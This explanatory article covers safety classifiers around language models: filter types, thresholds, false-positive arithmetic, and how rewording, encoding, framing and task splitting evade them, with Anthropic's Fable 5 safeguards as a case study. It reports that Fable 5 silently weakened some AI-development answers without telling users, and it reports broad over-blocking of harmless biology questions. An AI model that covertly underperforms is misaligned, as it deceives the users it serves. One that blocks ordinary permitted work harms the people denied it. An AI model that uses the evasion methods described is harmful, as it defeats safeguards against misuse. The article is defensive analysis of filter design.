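# Topic and content classifiers for language models: how well they hold when text is reworded, translated, encoded or split up

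## What topic filters are and how changed wording affects them

A topic filter is a classifier that decides whether a piece of text belongs to a subject that an AI system must not handle, or must handle only with care. Companies run these filters around large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly to stop the models from helping with biological weapons or computer intrusion. The filters can also block less dangerous subjects. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a help page for Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. A filter that keeps a model inside one field, or out of another, is a domain fence.

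The filter is separate from the model it protects. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a filter is there for when that training fails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement issued before the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection as layers of one defence. Layering makes sense because every layer misses some misuse. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US government's audit office, GAO, lists filtering user instructions and using separate detection models among the known defences. It also repeats the finding of the US standards institute NIST and others that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

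A supermarket might offer its customers a cooking assistant but not want it to give medical advice. Its topic filter must allow a question about how long to boil an egg and block one about how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. A question about what someone with coeliac disease can eat is harder to classify because it concerns both cooking and medicine, so somebody at the supermarket has to decide whether the filter should allow it.

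### Five kinds of filter

The simplest kind is a keyword list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes Amazon's version, which blocks exact matches in requests and answers. A list containing "dose" and "ibuprofen" would block the headache question. It would also block a cook's request that mentioned "a good dose of chilli", and it would let through any medical question that used neither word.

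An embedding filter is meant to compare texts by more than their spelling. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. The filter then acts on texts whose embeddings are close to those of known examples of the forbidden topic.

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a compact classifier for this job, traces the approach to Llama Guard, which sorts requests and answers by a list of risks. Most guard models have such a list built in, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adding a category requires new labels or new training. For example, a supermarket using one of these models has to accept the maker's definition of medical advice, even if its own is different.

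The fourth kind avoids this by giving a general model a written policy each time it is used, so the rule can be changed by editing the text. This approach is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model of this sort. The company says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its own internal version reads, and that a dedicated classifier may do better on complex risks.

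A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) instead of the text. Activation patterns differ between models, so a probe trained on one model does not carry over to another. OpenAI trains and tunes a new set of probes for each model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July.

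Large deployments combine these kinds. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a cascade of classifiers. Fast topical classifiers, some of them probes, run on all traffic and detect only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them fires, a slower reasoning model that uses more compute places the answer in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part.

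### Where a filter sits and what it does when it fires

A filter can read the request, the answer, or both. Amazon checks both against its denied topics. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Blocking a request early saves the computation needed to answer it. Reading the answer helps when the request reveals little. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that led to it.

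A topic filter can check more than what the user typed. Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its most capable public models, that its checks also cover files, memory, web search results and content from connected services. If a cooking assistant's topic filter worked this way, it could block a question about soup because the recipe page the assistant fetched ended with a paragraph on arthritis.

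A system can block a flagged request, but Anthropic more often uses a fallback, meaning that a less capable model answers instead. On the Fable models, flagged biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. OpenAI escalates to further checks. When one of its probes fires in the middle of an answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check runs, then either resumes or blocks. Users who cross certain risk thresholds may also face closer automated review, sometimes a human reviewer, and in serious cases a ban. The mildest option is to log the hit and let the text through, which suits a new filter whose error rates nobody knows yet.

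Anthropic also tried a less visible response when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer some requests about AI development, but with its effectiveness deliberately limited and no notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics replied that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. The company's help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among the topics that trigger a visible fallback. Besides raising a question of honesty, silent weakening makes a filter harder to maintain because users are unable to report mistakes they don't notice.

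### Scores, thresholds and errors

A keyword list either matches or doesn't. Other filters usually produce a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to belong to the forbidden topic, and act when the score is above a threshold. A false positive is harmless text that the filter blocks, and a miss (or false negative) is text that it should have blocked but let through. Here are invented counts for the cooking assistant over 1,000 requests.

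| Requests | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 asking for medical advice | 80 | 20 (misses) |
| 900 about cooking | 18 (false positives) | 882 |

Recall is how much of the text that should be blocked the filter actually blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is 18 out of 900, or 2%. Lowering the threshold might raise recall to 92% but also raise false positives from 18 to 70, and changing the threshold can't improve both numbers at once. Some makers offer this choice as separate versions of a model. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Aegis-Guard, a guard model with a Defensive version, which counts borderline text as unsafe, and a Permissive version, which counts it as safe.

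Recall alone says little about how good a filter is, since one that blocked everything would score 100%. It also depends heavily on the test. On a set that OpenAI built to be difficult, with many borderline cases, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so it missed nearly one in five cybersecurity cases. These figures are not rates for everyday traffic. In biology, recall was 87.7% for requests and 89.7% for answers, both below the overall figure, which suggests that checking requests and checking answers catch partly different cases.

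### Same meaning, new surface

All of these numbers hold only if the test text resembles what people will actually send. Sometimes the two may differ only in form. A customer can ask the cooking assistant about the headache without naming a drug, ask in Portuguese, or type the question in look-alike letters. Rewording, translation and encoding don't change the meaning, so the correct label stays the same. A tester can therefore measure their effect by classifying each text before and after the change and counting how often the label flips.

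Task splitting is a different problem, in which someone divides a task into requests that each look harmless. Suppose a customer wants a diet for a kidney complaint and, over a week, asks how much potassium there is in one vegetable after another. Each message is a fair cookery question, so the filter is right to pass it, but together the answers give the customer something close to the advice the supermarket wanted to keep out.

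Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, describe the same difficulty within single conversations. They collected 1,364 dialogues in which people tried to get past a model's safeguards, averaging about three such prompts each. They argue that when intent is spread over harmless-looking turns, labels based on harm give little signal about the steps in between. More training examples in more phrasings will not fix this, because there is no single text to label. Any remedy has to involve checking several requests together. OpenAI has automated systems that look across conversations for patterns "that would not be clear from any single moment".

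Rewording seems the easier of the two, since a good enough classifier could in principle classify every version correctly. Existing classifiers are not yet close to doing this, and theorists have proved limits on what filters can achieve in general.

### Why a trained classifier leans on surface cues

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores separate the examples marked "block" from those marked "allow", and any feature that separates them will work. If every medical example for the cooking filter contained the name of a drug, and no cooking example did, then spotting drug names would sort the training data perfectly, and the filter could end up working like a keyword list that takes more computation to run.

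In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the labels in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guard models. Of its 21,286 answers to harmful requests, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". Each label may well be correct, since refusals are normally harmless. But an answer can contain both refusal language and harmful material, and the training set had no examples of this. The guard model trained on it treated refusal wording as a sign of harmlessness. In tests, such wording changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful answers, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences.

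Two guard models trained on a more varied dataset, which included 5,200 added safe answers in many styles, changed their verdicts on only about 5% of the harmful answers. The models also differ in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole effect. All three models scored about the same on the usual benchmark, which should worry anyone choosing a filter. On unmodified text, the vulnerable model had an F1 score of 75.9 (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that were correct), and the two sturdier ones had 74.0 and 73.4. Relying on the shortcut raises a model's score when the test set has the same regularities as the training set.

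Ordinary rewording can have a similar effect even when nobody is trying to deceive the filter. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a guard model's scores for two polite refusals that the paper treats as equivalent. The scores run from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41 and so was classified as unsafe, which would be a false positive in a live system. The word "unsafe" in the second refusal may have been enough to lower its score. An audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that guard models react to particular words, since it found that the verdicts of three guard models correlated with those of a plain word blocklist. This is weaker evidence, because harmful text often contains the words on such lists, so even a perfect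 classifier would show some correlation.

The protected model is the other half of the explanation. Filters have to be fast, so they tend to be small. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's own filters as smaller AI systems. The model behind the filter has usually learned from far more text, in more languages and notations, and can often understand a request in a form that never occurred in the filter's training data. This difference creates the danger, because a disguise that neither the filter nor the model could decipher would gain the sender nothing.

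Developers can narrow the gap by varying the training data. For Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic generated examples of allowed and forbidden content, translated them into several languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It then invited the public to test the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of eight test questions held more than 300,000 chats between them. Four of them got past all eight, none before the sixth day. The most effective methods included encoding text and replacing revealing words with harmless ones. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas an operator with a live product could have retrained them after the first success.

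## Deciding what to block and how many harmless requests to lose

Training a filter requires first writing down what it should block. The rule can cover a whole topic or only the requests within it whose answers could do harm.

For the cooking assistant, a rule covering the whole topic might be "anything about health". Two employees labelling example requests would nearly always agree on how to apply it, but they would also block the coeliac question, and probably one about whether brown rice has more fibre than white. A narrower rule, such as "advice that could hurt someone if it were wrong", allows the rice question. However, the employees then have to judge consequences, so they will disagree more often, and a classifier trained on their labels will be less reliable on borderline requests.

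A broad rule is usually right for a domain fence. A bank that doesn't want its assistant to give investment advice wants to block all such advice, including good advice. Biology and hacking are harder because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone working on a project like that could send the same request, word for word, as someone planning a poisoning.

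Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 at first blocked nearly the whole topic. Two months later, the company narrowed it to focus more on the risky parts.

### Almost all of biology

On earlier models, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow rule because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, without any explicit training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

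A broad rule is also quicker to build because the classifier doesn't have to learn fine distinctions. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise rule would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. With the broad rule, programmers and lawyers could use Fable 5 in June, though biologists mostly got Opus instead.

Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. They were unevenly distributed. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, gave the model 120 harmless questions from a standard set of multiple-choice exams soon after launch. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

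| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test's main result was that the classifier blocked four more questions in school biology than in virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, that gap could easily be chance. The gap between biology and philosophy is far too large for that. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

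Blocking the giraffe question was plainly a false positive if the filter was meant to stop only harmful requests, but not if it was meant to enforce a rule that covers almost all biology. In the second case, the classifier applied the rule correctly, and any mistake was in the rule. Anyone who publishes a false positive rate should say whether it counts blocked requests that were harmless or blocked requests that the rule allows, because retraining can fix a classifier that misapplies its rule but can't fix a bad rule.

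### Four categories of cybersecurity

Anthropic distinguished between types of cybersecurity requests from the start, rather than treating the whole topic alike. In July, it published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers learn to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
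| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited category when it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. This includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as ways of avoiding detection, because they are so common in real attacks. Wording alone isn't enough to tell prohibited activities from benign ones. For example, the list classes taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, but debugging malware as prohibited.

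High-risk dual use is the hardest category for any filter that works on text. A hired security tester and a criminal hacker do the same things to a computer system. They differ in who they are and whether the owner agreed. More training data would not help, because the request doesn't reliably show either of these, and anyone can type that they have permission. The filter can only block both or allow both. Telling them apart requires vetting the person, which Anthropic does through separate access programmes.

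The rule for finding software flaws also depends on something outside the text: what other models can do. Anthropic wanted to block "high-uplift" searches, which uncover flaws that other widely available models would miss, and allow the rest because defenders need them. This policy makes sense, but its labels go out of date as competing models improve. A request that was high-risk in July may be low-risk by December, and a classifier trained on the July labels will still block it.

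Anthropic also listed what these classifiers are not meant to block, including scams without malware, cheating in games and automated purchasing. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and the company doesn't consider others harmful. A list like this is worth writing for any filter, because without one an outside tester might count a scam that got through as a miss even though the filter was never meant to stop it.

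### The safety margin and reworded text

Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, mostly by design. Its classifier acts on requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin then grew in practice when the model returned from a brief withdrawal, because Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

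A lower threshold blocks more harmless requests, but it also gives some protection against rewording. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.85 and the threshold is 0.7. A rewording that lowers the score by 0.25, to 0.6, gets through. If the threshold were 0.4, the same rewording would be blocked, and the sender would need one that lowered the score by at least 0.45 while still getting a useful answer from the model.

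More generally, let *t* be the threshold and suppose a kind of rewording never lowers a score by more than *d*. Any text that scored above *t* + *d* before rewording still scores above *t* afterwards, so the filter's recall on reworded text at threshold *t* is at least its recall on the original text at threshold *t* + *d*. A builder can estimate *d* by scoring test texts before and after rewording and finding the drop that only, say, 5% of them exceed. Lowering the threshold by that amount restores most of the lost recall, and running the filter at the new threshold on ordinary harmless traffic shows how many harmless requests it would block.

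This works only while *d* is small. Pinneri and Louizos compared two equivalent refusals whose scores differed by 0.57, and few operators could accept a margin that wide. Encoding the text may shift a score even more. A margin can cover the ordinary variation in a classifier's scores, but larger shifts require a better classifier or a step that converts disguised text back to plain language before classification.

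The margin can also come from the rule about what to block instead of the threshold. Anthropic warns that capable adversaries make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This can get a request past a filter that blocks only harmful biology, but not past one that blocks all biology, because that filter blocks ordinary biology research too. The sender would have to hide that the request is about biology at all, which takes a bigger change and is more likely to spoil the answer.

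Anthropic also argues that a rewording that gets a request just past the boundary usually reaches only material inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. At the end of June the company put every reported bypass of Fable 5 in this minor group. The argument is sound for small shifts, but it assumes that a text's distance from the boundary reflects how dangerous it is. A classifier that relies on surface cues can give a very dangerous request a score so low that the margin doesn't cover it.

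Telling users about each block also calls for a wider margin. A user who sees every fallback can change the wording, try again and learn where the boundary is. Anthropic gave this as its reason for initially hiding its limits on AI development work, a policy it had reversed by 11 June (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). In a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company argued that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while hidden ones can be narrower and make very few false positives. If that is right, Fable 5 loses some harmless requests because its safeguards are visible.

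### How the boundary moved

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail. The constitution is the set of written rules on allowed and blocked content used to produce the classifier's training data. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

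Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

According to the announcement, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is a different measurement, and if it is the accurate one, virologists may have noticed no change, because most of their requests are not elementary.

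Neither figure shows whether the filter became better or just more lenient. An operator can cut false positives by moving the boundary, which lets more harmful text through, or by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which can cut them without necessarily letting more through. Anthropic says it did some of both. Readers would need the miss rates before and after the change, measured on the same harmful requests, to tell the two effects apart, and the announcement doesn't include them. Anyone reporting this kind of improvement should publish the miss rate alongside the false-positive rate.

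The September release also changed the cybersecurity rule to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software. Penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the new rule allows searches that the old filter blocked on purpose. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at launch but were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

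Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It differs from the restricted Mythos 5.2 only in its safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The biology boundary seems unchanged since August. Anthropic's help page covers all three Fable models and gives 6 August as the date of the latest biology classifier. It lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as areas where a large fraction of dual-use requests fall back. For cybersecurity, it lists exploits, malware and attack tools as targets. Fable 5.2 can help with routine security work, but Anthropic warns users to expect high fallback rates there as well.

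These boundaries depend on what a particular model can do, not on biology or hacking as subjects. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. When a virology question, for example, triggers them, the previous model, Opus 5, answers instead. Opus 5 has no biology fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research tasks that worry the company. Someone who copied Fable's rules to protect a much weaker model would lose the same harmless requests but prevent very little harm.

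### Who pays for false positives

Wrongful blocks mostly affect biologists and security workers. Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on new models, admires Fable 5 but in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "(sometimes comically)" broad. The user bug reports listed in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* include one about a refusal to edit a security architect's CV. Another user reported a block on a session containing only the word "hello!". The CV refusal looks like a filter reacting to the topic, since the request involved no dangerous task. Initial testing reported by longform.social pointed to the same problem, although the exam test, with no blocks on 15 computer security questions, suggests that the filter allowed textbook knowledge.

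A critic quoted by Fortune objected more broadly to the limits on AI development, saying that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress". The objection applies at least as strongly to biology, where Anthropic itself expects AI to do the most good.

Anthropic didn't dispute that the filters blocked too much. It replied that it had known this would frustrate legitimate users and had accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone. It asked users to report mistakes and promised narrower filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the September changes as a response to customers' concerns.

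Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much Fable's stricter filters lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Fable scored about five points lower even though Opus models completed the tasks that triggered its filters. This fallback also complicated independent testing of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each switch of model in a separate log, so testers who didn't search the logs were scoring a mixture of Fable and Opus.

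Developers who connect their own software to the model have to turn the fallback on, and until they do, a false positive leaves the program without an answer. Anthropic also charges for some blocks that come before any output, including those in biology, to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. It justifies this by noting that false positive rates are lowest in those categories. But a researcher whose question Anthropic deliberately blocks as dual use still pays, and that block presumably isn't counted as a false positive.

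A filter shouldn't simply let scientists through, or assume that a request is safe because it reads like the work of a professional. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* on a collection of misuse cases from Anthropic. 24matins' *Anthropic a bloqué des chercheurs après des usages sensibles de Claude* (2026) counts five biology cases, on subjects such as chikungunya, avian flu and toxins, and notes that legitimate research is hard to tell from dangerous use.

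### When harmful requests are rare

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 of them. The table compares two false positive rates.

| Per day | False positive rate 0.38% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
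| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 0.25% | about 2% |

Cutting the false positive rate to less than a seventh of its earlier value spares 33,000 people a day from being wrongly flagged, but only about one flag in 54 is correct. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For half the flags to be correct in this case, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless request in 100,000.

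If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the better filter would need about 53 reviewers working eight hours a day, and the worse one nearly 400. The chance of a false alarm also grows over a conversation. With a false positive rate of 0.25% per request and independent mistakes, a session of 20 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. A rate per session, such as the one Anthropic gave at launch, therefore can't be compared directly with a rate per request.

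A filter may be worth running even if 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Let *F* be the harm done by blocking a harmless request and *M* the harm done by letting a harmful one through. Blocking is worthwhile when the chance that the request is harmful exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is 10,000 times *F*, the operator should keep a safety margin and block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

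The choice of threshold depends on the chance that a request near it is harmful, which is lower than the average for all flagged requests. If the operator of the better filter lowered the threshold to raise recall from 95% to 99%, and the false positive rate rose to 0.38%, the filter would catch four more harmful requests a day and flag 33,000 more harmless ones, or 8,250 for each harmful one. The change is just worth making if missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, but not if it is 5,000 times as bad. Nobody knows the true ratio for biological weapons. Even a threshold chosen by feel assumes some ratio that nobody has examined, so an operator who writes down an estimate at least lets others challenge it.

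What the system does after a flag also affects the calculation. A fallback justifies a wider margin than a refusal because it lowers *F*: the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Banning the user raises *F* greatly. If a wrongful ban is 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, and *M* stays the same, the operator should be at least 9% sure that a request is harmful before banning anyone. With the better filter in the table, a single flagged request has about a 2% chance of being harmful, which is enough for a fallback but not for a ban.

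## Choosing the classifier and where it sits

If a classifier gives a harmful request a lower score than a harmless one, no threshold will block the harmful request and allow the harmless one. How often this happens depends partly on the kind of classifier. Embedding filters are a good place to start because readers can check their arithmetic by hand.

### How an embedding filter computes a score

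The builder first collects examples of the forbidden topic and runs each one through an embedding model. The filter can keep all of the resulting embeddings or only their average, the centroid. When a request arrives, the same model embeds it, and the filter measures how closely its direction matches that of the centroid or the nearest example. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

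cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in *u* and *v*, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter acts if the similarity is above the threshold.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the centroid of the cooking assistant's medical examples is (1, 0).

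| Request | Embedding | Similarity to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain medical question | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 |
| The same question, reworded | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.53 |
| A harmless question about diet | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.65 |

The first score is 0.9 / √(0.81 + 0.09), or about 0.95. A threshold of 0.7 misses the reworded question. A threshold of 0.5 catches it but also blocks the diet question. A threshold of 0.6 is worse than either, because it blocks the diet question and still misses the reworded one. The diet question scores higher than the reworded question, so any threshold that catches the reworded question also blocks the diet question.

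Adding more medical examples won't separate the reworded question from the diet question, because the two have almost the same embedding. If we add the reworded question to the examples and score each request against the nearest one, the reworded question scores 1, but the diet question scores 0.99, which is higher than the plain medical question's 0.95. Adding harmless examples may help, because a classifier trained on both kinds can learn which numbers in the embedding distinguish them.

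### Training a classifier on embeddings

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such classifiers on the same embeddings. The filter decodes any encoded passages it finds, then a small embedding model turns the request into 384 numbers. A classifier converts these into a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks any request that scores 0.25 or more.

The best classifier had a recall of 95.9%. Logistic regression, which does little more than multiply each number in the embedding by a learned weight and add up the results, reached 94.7%, so most of the performance comes from the embedding. A classifier that looked only at the five nearest examples had a recall of 86.0%, but a larger share of its flags were correct than any other classifier's.

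The filter is fast, averaging 55 milliseconds per request with overheads. Embedding a request took 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics card, and the quickest classifier added about 2 milliseconds. The slowest 1% of requests took about 285 milliseconds or more. The paper gives 255 milliseconds for the guard model Llama Guard 2, but that figure comes from earlier work on different hardware.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried three kinds of harmful text that the classifier had not seen in training.

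| Kind of harmful text | Caught at 0.25 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 requests with meaningless characters added | 100% | 0.79 |
| 100 encoded requests, decoded first | 100% | 0.63 |
| The encoded requests, left as they were | 7% | 0.09 |
| 60 requests inside a harmless-looking frame | 0% | 0.05 |

Meaningless characters barely affected the filter, and it could handle encoded text as long as the decoding step recognised the encoding. However, it missed every request that was framed to look harmless. The paper recommends sending scores near the threshold to a person or a slower model, but that wouldn't have caught these requests, because their score of 0.05 was far below the threshold of 0.25.

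Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60. The paper reports that this flagged no harmless prompts, since none of the 2,000 it tested scored above 0.027. That is hard to reconcile with its main test, where the share of flags that were correct implies that roughly 5% of harmless prompts scored above 0.25. Anyone adopting the lower threshold should first test it on their own harmless traffic. The tests did not cover paraphrased or translated prompts.

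All the harmful training prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. A classifier could therefore do well on such data by learning to tell the collections apart by style or usual subjects, without learning much about harm.

### Keeping the subject out of the label

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) designed their training data to avoid a similar problem. They wanted to detect urgent messages from cancer patients, using Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website. If most of the urgent examples are about liver metastases and most of the others are about parking, a classifier can predict urgency from the subject alone. It would then flag a calm question about metastases as urgent.

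They therefore paired harmless queries with more urgent ones on the same subject, which a language model wrote because real ones are rare. Subtracting the embedding of the calm query from that of the urgent one removes much of what the two have in common, including the subject. Averaging the differences over *N* pairs gives a single direction:

*w* = (1/*N*) Σ (embedding of urgent query − embedding of calm query)

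A new query's score is the dot product of its embedding and *w*, both scaled to length 1. The researchers also kept each subject entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that a classifier couldn't do well on the test by memorizing subjects. Despite their name, CG-Probes are embedding filters, because they use the output of a separate embedding model and not the protected model's activations.

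The researchers measured how well the scores agreed with two oncologists' grades on 90 real queries, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table compares CG-Probes with the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's model for applying written policies.

| What the oncologists graded | CG-Probes | gpt-oss-safeguard | Between the two oncologists |
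|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Distress or suicidal intent | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity of the subject | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The first two rows are close, but with so few queries the true difference could be as large as 0.18 either way. The researchers also used the same queries to choose the best embedding model for each row, which inflates the results for CG-Probes.

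The third row shows the result without pairs. Sensitivity depends on the subject, so nobody can write a calm and a sensitive query about the same thing. The subject explained 81% of the variation in these scores, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for distress. Řeháček and colleagues attribute this result to the missing pairs and don't conclude that embeddings lack the information.

This leak does no harm in a domain fence, which is meant to detect the subject, but it matters for narrower rules. If the supermarket wants to block only advice that could hurt someone if it were wrong, it should train the filter on pairs of questions about the same subject, such as a harmless question and a risky one about grapefruit. Without such pairs, the filter may learn to block every question about grapefruit.

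The researchers also used the pairs to check how much the filter depends on wording. A change in medical urgency moved a query's score 3.7 times as far as a paraphrase that kept the urgency the same, and for distress the ratio was 6.2. These are good signs, but paraphrasing still moved the medical score enough that it could flip the label of a query near the threshold.

Some newer embedding models accept a written instruction along with the text. An instruction describing medical urgency raised one model's agreement with the oncologists from 0.21 to 0.65 on the same queries, but the same kind of instruction for the sensitivity of the subject lowered it from 0.45 to 0.26. A builder should try such instructions but test each one.

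The main attraction of CG-Probes is speed. The OpenAI model took 2.9 seconds per query because it wrote about 360 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving its grades. CG-Probes handled about 30 times as many queries in the same time.

CG-Probes also missed fewer emergencies. The OpenAI model rated eight of 28 real emergencies as needing no action, while CG-Probes missed none. Letting the OpenAI model reason for longer raised its misses to 12 and its time to 7 seconds. However, CG-Probes escalated 19.5% of 133 harmless queries, and the OpenAI model escalated none. Much of the difference may therefore come from the threshold each system uses for escalation. A hospital can adjust the threshold for CG-Probes, which produce a continuous score, but the OpenAI model gave only a grade of 0, 1 or 2. With only 28 emergencies, a filter that misses one in ten on average would still catch them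 all about 5% of the time.

### Labelling an answer while the model writes it

A filter that checks only requests can't catch an answer that drifts off topic. A reply about soup may start with how to make stock and end with advice on which vegetables to eat for arthritis. A classifier run on the finished answer can catch this, but a single label for the whole answer doesn't show where the medical advice begins, and the customer may already have read it.

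*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes TopicScope, a probe that assigns a topic to each token as the model generates it. The seven possible topics are all business ones, including healthcare, legal matters and customer service. A language model computes its activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, whether it is processing existing text or generating new text, so the researchers could train the probe on finished, labelled conversations and then run it unchanged on live answers.

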